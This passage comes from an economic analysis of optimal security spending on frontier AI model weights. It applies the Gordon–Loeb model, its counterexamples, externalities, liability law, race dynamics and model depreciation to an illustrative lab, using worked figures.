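Now let u = S/v, the fraction of the original risk that remains. The same inequality becomes

z* ≤ vL·u·ln(1/u)

The slope of u·ln(1/u) is ln(1/u) − 1, which is positive below u = 1/e and negative above it, so the expression is largest at u = 1/e, where it equals 1/e. Optimal spending is therefore at most vL/e for any log-convex function. Lelarge's version of the proof also covers functions with kinks, where S_z does not exist.

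Intuitively, a company that has already spent a lot on security has little expected loss left to prevent. If the last dollar still removes enough of the remaining risk to pay for itself, each earlier dollar removed at least as large a proportion of the risk that remained when it was spent. After enough such dollars, too little risk is left for another dollar to pay for itself.

A company that spends at the ceiling saves only about 26% of its expected loss, because it spends 37% on security and still faces 37% in remaining expected loss. The illustrative lab saves 60% while spending less than half of the maximum.

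Lelarge also gives a reason to expect log-convexity. Suppose a company can choose from a list of controls, each of which has a price and multiplies the chance of a breach by some fraction. If the controls work independently, one that halves the risk still halves it after the company has bought others. A sensible company first buys the controls with the largest proportional reduction per dollar, so later purchases never give a larger proportional reduction per dollar than earlier ones. (Strictly, the company must also be able to buy part of a control, because whole controls may not add up to exactly its budget.) The argument depends on independence, which is doubtful for some of the controls at a frontier lab. For example, a limit on outgoing bandwidth only delays a thief if the lab has no monitoring.

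### Why greater vulnerability can justify less spending

Under class I, a company spends most on whatever is easiest to steal, but its spending rises more slowly than the risk. If the illustrative lab started with a 40% chance of theft instead of 20%, it would spend $532 million instead of $347 million, and its spending would fall from 17% to 13% of its expected loss. If the chance started at 1% or below, the lab would make no additional investment.

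Under class II, spending can fall as vulnerability rises. When *v* is close to 1, raising it to a higher power hardly changes it, so each dollar reduces the vulnerability very little. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, with a potential loss of $400,000, a company should spend nothing if the vulnerability is below about 10%, because the information is already safe enough, or above about 70%, because protection costs too much.

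Gordon and Loeb give the example of a company that is secretly trying to sell one of its divisions. So many employees and business contacts know about the plan that monitoring them all could cost more than the secret is worth. The same may be true of some algorithmic secrets at a lab. If dozens of researchers know a training method and some of them later join competitors, the lab may get more protection per dollar from guarding its weights, which are stored on a limited number of computers.

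The weights are probably not in that position. If I fit a class II function to the illustrative lab, its spending rises until the initial chance of theft reaches about 94%, then falls. Willemson also doubts the class II function at the extreme where *v* is exactly 1 and no amount of money reduces the risk. Lelarge showed that spending never falls as vulnerability rises if an extra dollar lowers the breach probability at least as much for a more vulnerable asset as for a safer one. Class I functions meet this condition, but class II functions do not.

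A more important case for labs is one in which some of the risk comes from sources that no spending can reduce. Gordon and Loeb note that their bound still holds in this case, at least for class I. Suppose that five of the illustrative lab's 20 percentage points of risk come from state attackers it cannot stop at any price. The lab would then spend $287 million instead of $347 million, and its remaining chance of theft would be 8.9% instead of 4.5%. It would rationally spend less despite being in more danger, because less of its risk can be reduced by spending.

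### Misreadings of the 37% figure

The 37% bound is an upper limit on spending rather than a recommended amount. If the illustrative lab raised its spending from $347 million to the 37% limit of $736 million, the extra $389 million would reduce its own expected loss by only $208 million. The added protection might also benefit people outside the lab, but the calculation does not include their losses.

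Even careful summaries can encourage the mistake. Maryland Smith Research's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026), which reports on a new paper by Gordon, Loeb and Zhou about AI-driven attacks, correctly says that budgets should generally stay below 37% of expected losses. But it also calls the figure a "benchmark", so a hurried executive could easily take it for the recommended amount.

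The 37 percent limit is also a share of expected loss, not of revenue. Thirty-seven percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would be $6.3 billion, about three times the illustrative lab's expected loss for a whole year. Revenue matters in the model only because a company with more sales may have more to lose.

The bound is a share of the expected loss, not of the asset's value. The illustrative lab would lose $10 billion in a theft, and 37% of that is $3.7 billion, more than its entire expected loss. *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (Willemson, 2006) sometimes describes the bound as a share of the information's value, although its proofs use expected loss throughout. Gordon and Loeb warn that security vendors like to talk about the potential loss, which is typically about ten times the expected loss.

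Spending should be compared with the loss a lab would expect without it, which is $2 billion for the illustrative lab. A subtler error is to compare it with the expected loss that remains afterwards. Once the lab has spent its $347 million, that remaining loss is $447 million, so an auditor might conclude that the lab was spending 78% of its expected loss, about twice the permitted maximum. The correct figure is hard to estimate for a real lab because it already has many controls in place, and nobody can observe how often thieves would succeed without them.

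The bound's conditions are stated more carefully in some papers than in others. *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) limits the bound to Gordon and Loeb's two classes and mentions a counterexample. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) mentions "broad assumptions" but not log-convexity. It applies the bound to the cost of controlling AI agents, including human review and circuit breakers that stop an agent, and treats any programme that costs more than a third of the expected harm as "over-insuring". But a circuit breaker that works only when it is connected to every system the agent can reach may well violate log-convexity, in which case spending more than a third could be reasonable.

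### Functions that break the bound

Willemson found a function that satisfies all of Gordon and Loeb's original assumptions but not their bound. He started from

S(z, v) = v(1 − z/b)^k

for spending below *b*, with no risk at all from *b* upwards. The number *b* is the price of complete protection, and *k* determines how the curve bends. Each dollar removes fewer percentage points than the one before, as Gordon and Loeb require. But the proportion it removes keeps growing, because the last few dollars before *b* eliminate everything that is left.

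For this function, optimal spending is at most ((*k*−1)/*k*)^(*k*−1) of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb's smoothness condition requires *k* to be above 2, and as *k* approaches 2 this maximum share approaches 50%. In that case, complete protection would cost the illustrative lab about $2 billion a year, and the lab would spend roughly half that amount, $1 billion, leaving a 5% chance of theft.

To meet Gordon and Loeb's assumption that the risk never reaches zero, Willemson replaced the part of the curve beyond the optimum with a tail that only approaches zero. He also showed that if the second derivative is allowed to jump, *k* can approach 1. The curve is then almost a straight line, and optimal spending can approach 100% of the expected loss but not exceed it, because no protection can save more than the expected loss.

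As Willemson notes, Kjell Hausken had already produced counterexamples by departing further from the original assumptions. With one of Hausken's functions, early spending achieves little, then returns increase for a while before diminishing. A company with that function spends nothing when its vulnerability is low, but above some threshold it jumps straight to a substantial budget, because a small one would be wasted. *Investing in Cybersecurity* lists Willemson's and Hausken's results as cases where the 37% rule can fail.

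Fixed costs have a similar effect, as Gordon and Loeb point out. Suppose the illustrative lab had to spend $500 million on a secure data centre before any other measure worked. It would then spend $847 million in total, or 42% of its expected loss, and would still be better off than if it spent nothing. If the data centre cost more than about $1.2 billion a year, the lab would do best to spend nothing.

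The bound can also fail when attackers adjust to the defence. In Ebel and Mitra's model, optimal spending against such attackers is generally substantially higher than Gordon and Loeb's formula gives, and *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) also finds that they raise the optimum.

### Security levels as complete packages

RAND's security levels look more like Hausken's slow start than like a smooth class I function. A lab that has paid for half the controls needed for SL4 may get much less than half the protection, because the attackers that define a level look for whatever the lab has left open. If a state can bribe an engineer who has access to the weights, strong network encryption does little to stop it.

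Gordon, Loeb and Zhou studied a comparable choice among the four tiers of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which rank organisations from "Partial" to "Adaptive" by how rigorously they manage security risks. Reaching the third or fourth tier usually adds large fixed costs, such as the salary of a chief information security officer. They therefore propose that a company compare the costs and benefits of moving up a tier, and they suggest that the lower tiers may be right for small firms. To choose a tier, the company adds the cost of each one to the loss it would still expect there, and picks the tier with the lowest total. The same calculation works for RAND's levels, although these describe which attackers a lab can stop rather than how it manages risk.

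If the only alternative is to do nothing, the illustrative package that cuts the yearly chance of theft to 1% is worth up to $1.9 billion a year to the lab, or 95% of its expected loss. If the package cost $1 billion, a lab that followed the 37% rule would be wrong to decline it.

The answer changes if ordinary measures are also available. The lab can spend $347 million on them and bring its total cost, including the remaining expected loss, down to $794 million. The package leaves $100 million of expected loss, so it is better only if it costs less than $694 million, which is 35% of the original expected loss and within the bound. The exception therefore matters most when partial measures hardly work, as may well be the case against the attackers that define SL4 and SL5.

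A lab that has already bought the ordinary measures has even less reason to upgrade. Its remaining expected private loss is $447 million a year, so even perfect security would be worth no more than that to the lab. I think the model's most useful lesson about the gap between SL3 and SL4 is that a lab can be reasonably secure against criminals and still find, correctly, that the next level costs more than it would save the company.

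Companies sometimes have other reasons to move up a security level. Kanai and Matsuura (2026), in *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System*, adapted the model to a planned Japanese scheme that awards companies three, four or five stars for security and publishes the results. In their version, stars deter some attackers and bring in more business, but a company gets neither benefit until it spends enough to qualify. They found that subsidies for the three-star level can weaken the incentive to reach four, so companies stay at three. Frontier labs' RAND levels are not listed in any such public register.

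### AI deployment and the same square root

Gordon and Loeb take a company's vulnerability as given, but *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) treats it as partly the company's choice. In this model, a company decides how widely to use AI at the same time as it decides how much to spend on security. Each additional AI agent or automated workflow makes the company more productive but also gives attackers another way in and increases the damage they can do.

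Let *a* be the extent of deployment, *d* security spending, θ the capability of the AI and λ the severity of losses from a breach. (Choi writes α for deployment.) The probability of a breach is a/(a + d), and the damage is λaθ. For a given level of deployment, the best security spending is

d* = a(√(λθ) − 1)

and the probability of a breach falls to 1/√(λθ). If λθ is 1 or less, the company spends nothing. Choi is careful to add that the breach probability of 1 in that case means that the company leaves the extra exposure from AI undefended, not that a breach of the whole company is certain.

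The formula has the same form as the illustrative lab's because the underlying function is the same. Dividing the top and bottom of a/(a + d) by *a* gives 1/(1 + d/a), which is class I with β = 1, a starting vulnerability of 1 and an α of 1/a. Spending *a* halves the risk, so wider deployment, which raises *a*, makes each halving more expensive. In both models, the square root means that if the loss from a breach quadruples, the company only halves the remaining risk.

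Choi's main result concerns deployment. Let μ stand for how well the company's other processes suit AI. When λθ is above 1, the best level of deployment is

a* = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

Suppose λ is 2 and μ is 3. As capability rises from 1 to 2, the best level of deployment falls from about 2.2 to 2. The company uses less AI as the AI improves, because the added security burden outweighs the added productivity. Choi calls this the deployment paradox. Once capability exceeds λ, the best level of deployment rises again, reaching 4 at a capability of 8. If λ is 1 or less, the paradox never arises.

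The result depends on the assumption that companies give more capable systems broader access to data and more authority to act. Choi presents this as a description of companies with weak controls, not as a law about AI. If a company gives each system only the access its task requires, greater capability no longer increases the damage, and the paradox weakens or disappears. The model covers companies that use AI in general, including frontier labs, and a lab that lets its own models work on its training code or near its weights has an unusual amount at stake. Such a lab might gain more from restricting what the models can reach than from additional monitoring, because the restrictions reduce the potential damage and also let the lab use the models more widely.

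### Worst cases and catastrophes

A budget based on the average loss can look too small after a bad year. In *Application of the Gordon Loeb model to security investment metrics*, Carfora and Orlando (2024) combined a class I function with US data on breaches from 2010 to 2019 to simulate a typical business's yearly losses. They argue that a company should not rely only on the level of spending with the highest expected net benefit, because an extreme event could overwhelm it. They recommend also looking at value at risk, a measure from finance that gives the loss a company has only a small probability of exceeding.

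Value at risk works less well when a company faces one rare and very large loss. After spending the optimal amount, the illustrative lab has a 4.5% chance of losing $10 billion and otherwise loses nothing. Its value at risk is zero at the 95% confidence level and $10 billion at the 99% level, so a manager could justify almost any budget by choosing the confidence level.

Gordon and Loeb assume that the loss is smaller than some very large amount, and write that they did not intend the model for national assets or for losses that could be catastrophic. They reason that risk neutrality is unrealistic for losses that large, and that a risk-averse company would spend more. A $10 billion loss to a company with Anthropic's cash arguably stays within this limit, but the illustrative $10 trillion catastrophe does not. The $347 million optimum is therefore only what the lab should spend in its own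 interest.

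## Why a developer may spend less than society would want

The $347 million budget is right for a theft that costs the illustrative lab $10 billion, but it leaves out the $90 billion that the same theft costs everyone else on average. Economists call such a cost an externality, which is an effect of a decision that falls on others and that the decision-maker has no financial reason to consider. In the textbook case, a factory's smoke dirties the neighbours' laundry. The owner pays for the coal but not for the extra washing, so the factory burns more coal than the town as a whole would choose.

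In 2015 Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, added externalities to their model. Let L_P be the private loss and L_E the external loss. A lab that considers only itself minimises z + S(z, v)·L_P, while society would want it to minimise

z + S(z, v)·(L_P + L_E)

Only the size of the loss has changed, so the proof of the 37% bound still works. For log-convex functions, society's optimal spending is at most 1/e of the expected total loss:

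z* ≤ (1/e)·v·(L_P + L_E)

For the illustrative lab, the ceiling rises from $736 million to about $7.4 billion a year.

### The gap in the illustrative example

If the total loss is $100 billion, the number under the square root rises from 20 to 200, and the socially optimal spending is $1,314 million a year.

| Each year (illustrative) | Lab's optimum | Society's optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Security spending | $347 million | $1,314 million |
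| Chance of theft | 4.5% | 1.4% |
| Lab's expected loss | $447 million | $141 million |
| Everyone else's expected loss | $4,025 million | $1,273 million |
| Total cost | $4,819 million | $2,728 million |

Stopping security spending at $347 million costs society about $2.1 billion a year. An executive who capped security spending at 37% of the company's own expected loss would reject the larger budget, because it is 66% of that loss.

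The larger budget would leave the lab $661 million a year worse off and everyone else about $2.75 billion better off. In principle, the outsiders could pay the lab $661 million and still come out $2.1 billion ahead. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people who can bargain easily will make deals like this. But here the outsiders are most of the world's population, nobody knows who the victims would be, and each person would rather somebody else paid.

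The externality doesn't always change the decision. The lab prefers the package that cuts the chance of theft to 1% over ordinary measures if it costs less than $694 million a year, while society prefers it up to $1,728 million. At $600 million the lab would buy the package out of self-interest, but at $1 billion it would decline, even though society would be better off with the package.

### How much the answer depends on the harm

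The $90 billion is the least certain number in the example, so the next table varies it. The last column uses the class II function, under which every halving of the risk costs $100 million.

| External loss per theft (illustrative) | Society's optimum | Remaining chance of theft | Society's optimum under class II |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 billion | $516 million | 3.2% | $472 million |
| $90 billion | $1,314 million | 1.4% | $712 million |
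| $900 billion | $4,166 million | 0.5% | $1,030 million |

If one analyst's estimate of the harm is a hundred times another's, the budget they recommend will be only about eight times as large, because spending grows roughly with the square root of the loss. Under class II, it will be just over twice as large. Both analysts would recommend that the lab spend more than it does now.

Guessing too low costs more than guessing too high. If society settles on $516 million in security spending and the external loss is really $900 billion, the error costs $21.6 billion a year. If it settles on $4,166 million and the external loss is really $9 billion, the error costs $3.1 billion.

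### From the example to real labs

The example shows what follows from its numbers. The argument that real labs spend too little needs four claims about the world:

1. A theft would do a lot of harm to people outside the lab.
2. The lab would not have to pay for that harm.
3. More spending would make a theft less likely.
4. No other motive leads the lab to spend the extra money.

The claim about harm holds even if the amount is very uncertain, as the table shows. It fails only if the average external loss is close to zero, for instance because anyone can already download an equally capable model. A thief is free of the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage companies to deploy their models safely, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. This is one reason to expect more harm from a thief than from the lab.

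A company that ignores harm to others may also take on too much risk. Choi finds that when part of the loss from a breach falls on outsiders, companies deploy capable AI at least as widely as society would want, and often more widely. In the earlier numerical case, with a capability of 2 and a loss severity of 2, the best level of deployment for the company is 2. If counting outsiders' losses doubles the severity, the best level for society is about 0.3. Security spending also falls, from 2 to about 0.6, although spending per unit of deployment rises by more than 80%. So society might sometimes prefer that the company deploy much less AI and spend less on security.

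### Whether the lab would have to pay

If courts made the lab compensate every victim in full, the lab would bear the external loss itself and the gap would close. US law goes further in this direction than one might expect. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) imagines a lab whose weak protection lets an insider steal a model and use it to kill many people. Negligence law would apply, because it includes a general duty to take reasonable care not to enable someone else's crime, but product liability would not, because the lab neither sold nor distributed the model.

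The lab's lawyers would reply that the thief caused the deaths. A third party's deliberate crime can count as an intervening cause, which ends the liability of whoever was careless earlier. But according to the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, the crime does not end liability if the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. Protecting model weights poorly is careless largely because somebody might steal and misuse them.

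The closest precedent is a lawsuit over a death from anthrax. Robert Stevens, a photo editor in Florida, died in 2001 after inhaling spores sent through the post, and his widow sued the US government over security at its laboratories. In 2008 Florida's supreme court recognised a duty to guard such material against theft and criminal use. The government settled in 2011 for $2.5 million.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios for *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that under current law courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful. People harmed in an attack that used a stolen model would therefore have to show negligence while the industry is still working out what reasonable care means. They would also have to show which model the attacker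 used. Ramakrishnan notes that this is hard for openly released models because the developer has no record of their use. The developer would also have no record of how a stolen model was used on the thief's computers.

A victim must also show that better security would have prevented the harm. That is difficult if the thief was a government that could have defeated it too. Courts sometimes relax this requirement when the defendant was clearly careless. But they offer no remedy for a shift in the military balance between countries, which may be the largest loss.

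Even a victim who wins in court can't collect more than the lab has. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how this weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as a liability of $30,000. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage. The utility may invest too little in the plant's safety, or build it even though society would be better off without it.

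Suppose the illustrative lab faced strict liability, victims always won their cases, and the lab had $131 billion, as much as Anthropic has on hand. A catastrophe would cost others $10 trillion, but the lab could pay at most $131 billion. Since a theft has a 0.9% chance of causing a catastrophe, the lab's liability would average $1.2 billion per theft, rather than the $90 billion it would average if the lab could pay in full. This liability would raise the lab's optimal security budget from $347 million to $373 million. If its owners stood to lose a company worth $1 trillion, the average loss would be $9 billion and the optimal budget $516 million.

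Shavell found the problem milder under negligence, because a company that takes due care owes nothing. If a court set due care at $1,314 million of spending, meeting that standard would cost the illustrative lab $1,456 million a year, including its own expected loss. Falling short would be cheaper unless the owners had at least about $2.25 trillion to lose. Under strict liability, the lab has the right incentive only if its owners have the full $10 trillion to lose. Few companies are worth even $2.25 trillion, although Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is one of them.

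Ramakrishnan prefers negligence for the same reason. Under strict liability, a lab worth less than $1 trillion has no financial reason to prefer a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage to a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion. But Shavell treated care as effort rather than money. MacMinn's *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (2002) found that strict liability produces more care than negligence when care costs money, as security does. Victims cannot collect money already spent on precautions, so care is cheaper for a company that expects to go bankrupt. This probably matters little for the illustrative lab, which would face a ruinous catastrophe about once in 2,500 years.

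Under either rule, liability makes a lab take into account some of the losses others would bear, but usually only a small share when the harm is catastrophic.

### Whether more spending would help

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage thinks that defending against a determined government is sometimes worth the trouble and that model weights are a good place to concentrate the effort. Some people in the field think that labs cannot stop such an attacker, or could do so only by slowing research too much. Brundage rejects this view but takes it seriously. Attackers need to succeed only once, have many ways in, and can spend enormous sums. Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, reportedly cost about $1 billion to build and use.

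*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls security against superpowers implausible and recommends defending against well-funded terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders instead. Setting superpowers aside would narrow the gap between what the lab spends and what society would want, but not close it. If we again assume that five of the illustrative lab's 20 percentage points of risk come from states that no amount of spending could stop, the lab would spend $287 million and society would want it to spend $1,125 million. Almost all of society's case for a larger budget comes from risks that the lab can reduce.

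A stronger defence can make theft by a state less likely, even if it can't make it impossible. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish says that advanced states can break into almost any target but have to choose carefully because the attacks are expensive. Each use of an unknown software flaw risks revealing it, and finding a replacement can cost millions of dollars.

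Ladish's own example, though, shows that a large budget doesn't guarantee security. The United States spent more than $50 billion developing the designs and other intellectual property for the F-35 fighter and had strong reasons to protect them. Chinese hackers got many of the plans by first breaking into less secure contractors.

### Reputation, staff and mission

Labs have reasons besides legal liability to protect their weights. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that companies fear a lawsuit's harm to their reputation more than the damages they might have to pay. But the illustrative lab's $10 billion private loss already includes lost reputation and lost customers, so they are not a separate motive. A theft also harms a lab's reputation only if people find out about it, and Ladish says that victims never detect most attacks by states.

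Staff and mission are different because people may care about harm that costs the company nothing. If the illustrative lab valued each dollar of harm to others at only ten cents of its own money, it would spend $516 million on security, and about half of the $2.1 billion annual waste would disappear. The directors of a public benefit corporation like Anthropic may legally make such a choice. Ramakrishnan warns against assuming either that AI companies are purely selfish or that they are much more altruistic than other makers of dangerous products.

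Their record so far fits that description. In 2022 Anthropic's security team had two people working part-time, according to Ladish, who was one of them. By early 2024 it had a few dozen people and planned to double. Ladish guessed then that existing motives might be enough for companies to reach SL3, and perhaps for some to reach SL4, but not SL5. Nearly three years later, security reviews reported by the *Financial Times* put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some developers have made no public security commitments.

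Falling short of SL5 does not prove that a lab spends less than society would want. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of a company's total budget. Anthropic's costs in the third quarter of 2026 ran at about $70 billion a year, so a third would be about $23 billion. The illustrative package avoids $19 billion of expected total loss a year, so at $23 billion a year it would not be worth buying even for society as a whole, unless the chance that a theft leads to a catastrophe were above about 1.1%. A real estimate of SL5's cost could strengthen or reverse this conclusion.

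Competition discourages even well-intentioned companies from spending on security. A company that spends a third of its budget on security falls behind rivals that don't, which Ladish describes as a tragedy of the commons. Some companies may also spend too little to protect their own interests. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) reports that theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in its games. Players who had neglected security often discovered near the end that a theft might have undone all their work. A game is weak evidence about real companies, but these players forgot to protect themselves even though they had every reason to.

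### What customers will pay for

Customers are another possible source of money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a lab that rents one AI model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies whose reputations suffer when their chatbot gives their customers bad legal advice.

The lab first decides how much safety training to do. Each company then negotiates a fee with the lab, decides whether to add safety training of its own, and competes for customers. Accidents cost the lab nothing directly, but it still has a reason to prevent them, because a safer model is worth more to the companies and the lab captures part of that value in the fee.

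A company's cost per unit of output is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here *n* is the amount of safety data the lab uses, *k* is the amount the company adds, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the lab's data suits the company's work. The number *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the size of the safety penalty, and β determines how quickly more data reduces that penalty. Tsoy points out that this formula has the same mathematical form as one of Gordon and Loeb's functions, class I, with data in place of dollars.

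Competition generally leads the companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because each wins sales from the others. The lab may invest too little, because it keeps only part of the value it creates. If the companies pay a flat subscription and still do some safety training of their own, the lab produces φ^(1/(1−ρ)) of the amount of safety data that would maximise the industry's profit, where φ is the lab's bargaining power. With φ and ρ both at one half, it produces a quarter of that amount. The companies would gain by jointly paying the lab to do more, but they don't do so because each negotiates separately.

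Tsoy finds that minimum safety standards increase investment, but that very strict ones could slow adoption or drive the lab out of the market. Subsidies increase investment and profits but require public money. These results cover everyday errors, and Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

A travel agency will pay more for a chatbot that makes fewer embarrassing mistakes. But unless it fears for its own data, it has little reason to pay more for one that is harder to steal, because most of the people harmed by a stolen model would be strangers. So even the partial incentive in Tsoy's model nearly disappears when a lab decides how well to guard its weights.

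### Would better security make a race worse?

*Hot Take*, an online essay, argues that securing AI labs could do more harm than good. If anyone could steal any model, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, so few would pay to do it. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build AI that matched people at most tasks could dominate everyone else. Each improvement in security therefore increases both the reward for winning the race and the fear of losing it.

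The essay also includes evidence against its own argument. OpenAI raised $40 billion at a time when, in the essay author's view, governments could almost certainly have stolen its models, so weak security did not prevent the race. Investors may have expected a lead of a few months to be valuable, or reasoned that a thief would still lack OpenAI's customers and chips.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) claims that theft, or the threat of it, makes a large lead harder to achieve and so modestly reduces the benefit of racing. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that a theft could erase years of advantage and make the race more intense.

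*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a simple model of a race, devised by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, that contains both effects. Each firm chooses a level of safety between 0 (certain disaster) and 1 (no risk), and cutting safety improves its chance of winning. Enmity, *e*, measures how bad a firm considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster, so 0.4 means the firm considers it 40% as bad.

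Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ, and that each unit of safety a firm gives up moves it forward by one unit. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can draw level by choosing *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)·s. The leader can therefore be as safe as

s = Δ / e

before the runner-up finds it worthwhile to overtake, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. A theft that halves the lead raises that chance to 75%. But so does a doubling of enmity, which could happen if strong security convinced the runner-up that losing would be permanent. The objection is right only if security increases enmity by a larger proportion than it increases the lead, and nobody has measured either.

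The objection also concerns companies and states that want to win a race. It is not a reason to let criminals or terrorists steal the weights, and *Hot Take* accepts that the case for security is much stronger for anyone worried mainly about misuse.

### Theft that helps other people

Theft could have benefits, but it is a poor substitute for releasing a model, since it gives the model to the thief and not to defenders. Ramakrishnan argues that releasing a model with strong hacking abilities might sometimes be good for society, because it could help defenders more than attackers. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that if a thief publishes the weights, they would also reach terrorists, who are far more likely than states to build biological weapons.

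A more serious version of the argument is that theft could help preserve the balance of power. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) warns that if a country cannot spy on a rival's project to build superhuman AI, it may attack the project instead. The paper also notes that the wartime Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union despite its secrecy. If a stolen model sometimes prevents a war, the external loss from theft by a major state is smaller than it looks and could even be negative. That would weaken the case for SL5 but barely affect the case for SL3. Relying on this would be dangerous, because a lab cannot choose which country steals its model or what that country does with it.

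Security at one lab can also affect the others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that a well-protected target can send attackers elsewhere, and *The Adversarial Discount* cites work in which this kind of effect leads to overinvestment, the reverse of the usual finding.

### Security or safety research

A lab with a fixed budget for reducing risk might fund security by cutting research on making its models safe. In the illustrative example, when the lab spends $347 million on security, the next dollar saves the lab one dollar and everyone else nine. Moving that dollar from safety research is a mistake only if it would have prevented more than ten dollars of harm there. At $1,314 million, the next dollar saves only one dollar in total, and many other uses of the money could be better. The trade-off exists only if the money comes from safety research rather than from, say,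 marketing or computing power.

Spending on safety and spending on security partly depend on each other. A thief can cheaply undo a model's safety training. Ladish's research group removed it from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Many plans for handling more dangerous models also rely on the developer to proceed carefully, and Ladish doubts that someone willing to steal a model would follow such plans.

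## How fast-falling model value and the cost of delay change the optimum

A theft costs the illustrative lab $10 billion no matter when it happens. A real lab would lose much less if somebody stole last year's model, because most customers would already have moved on to something better or cheaper. This fall in value, called depreciation, is one reason a lab might spend less on security than a calculation with a fixed loss suggests. Another is that security can slow research, and a lab that releases its models late loses sales.

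### How quickly models lose value

A closed model, whose owner keeps the weights private, loses value when someone releases a better model. It also loses value when someone publishes the weights of a model about as good, because customers can then run that model without paying the closed model's owner.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that model. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to score higher outright. From January 2023 to October 2025, the average had been three months. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and labs do not always release their best models.

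A more recent measurement gives a similar result. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when the weights were released in November, and it grows by one day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

Developers also replace their closed models quickly. According to Epoch AI's release dates, OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and then GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 by 23 April 2026, about one every nine weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 about ten weeks apart.

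Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of a given level of performance was also falling, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the task. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best open model in September scored three points below the closed leader on one index and cost 60% as much.

It is harder to say how much revenue a closed model loses when an open one catches up. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) argues that parts of the model business are becoming commodities, as rival products grow too similar to command different prices. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says the latest open models can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. But *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) describes closed models as more robust and useful than open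 ones with similar benchmark scores. Customers also take time to switch. A six-month half-life for a model's commercial value, the low end of PitchBook's range for how long a benchmark lead lasts, is therefore probably on the short side.

### The expected loss over one model's life

Let V be what a theft would cost the lab on the day it releases a model, and let δ be the rate at which that loss shrinks, so that after *t* years it is V·e^(−δt). Let *h* be the theft hazard, the yearly rate at which thieves succeed. The chance that nobody has stolen the weights by time *t* is e^(−ht). Counting only the first theft, the expected loss over the model's whole life is

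∫ h·e^(−ht) · V·e^(−δt) dt = V · h / (h + δ)

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. The thief is in effect racing against depreciation, and the faster the value falls, the less is left by the time of an average theft.

A hazard of 0.2 means an 18% chance of theft within a year, close to the illustrative 20%.

| Half-life of the model's value | δ | Expected lifetime loss, as a share of V |
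|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.39 | 13% |
| One year | 0.69 | 22% |
| Two years | 0.35 | 37% |
| No depreciation | 0 | 100% |

(The 37% in this table has nothing to do with the Gordon–Loeb bound.)

An executive could read the first row as a reason to ignore 87% of the loss. If the illustrative lab used $1.3 billion instead of $10 billion in its budget calculation, it would spend about $60 million a year on security rather than $347 million.

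### Why a lab that keeps releasing models saves much less

That would be a mistake, because the formula follows a single model until it is worthless, and a lab does not stop at one model. Each time it releases a successor, it has something fresh to steal. If a lab replaces its model every *T* years with one of equal value, the average value at risk, as a share of the fresh value, is

(1 − e^(−δT)) / (δT)

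With a six-month half-life and a new model every six months, this comes to 72%. The illustrative lab's average private loss falls from $10 billion to $7.2 billion, and its optimal spending falls from $347 million to about $280 million. If it released a new model every nine weeks, as OpenAI did, the average would be 89% and the optimum about $320 million.

The shape of the decline matters less than one might expect. Suppose a model kept its full value for four months, until a free substitute arrived, and then lost all of it. With a new model every six months, the average value would be 67% of full value, and the optimum would be $265 million.

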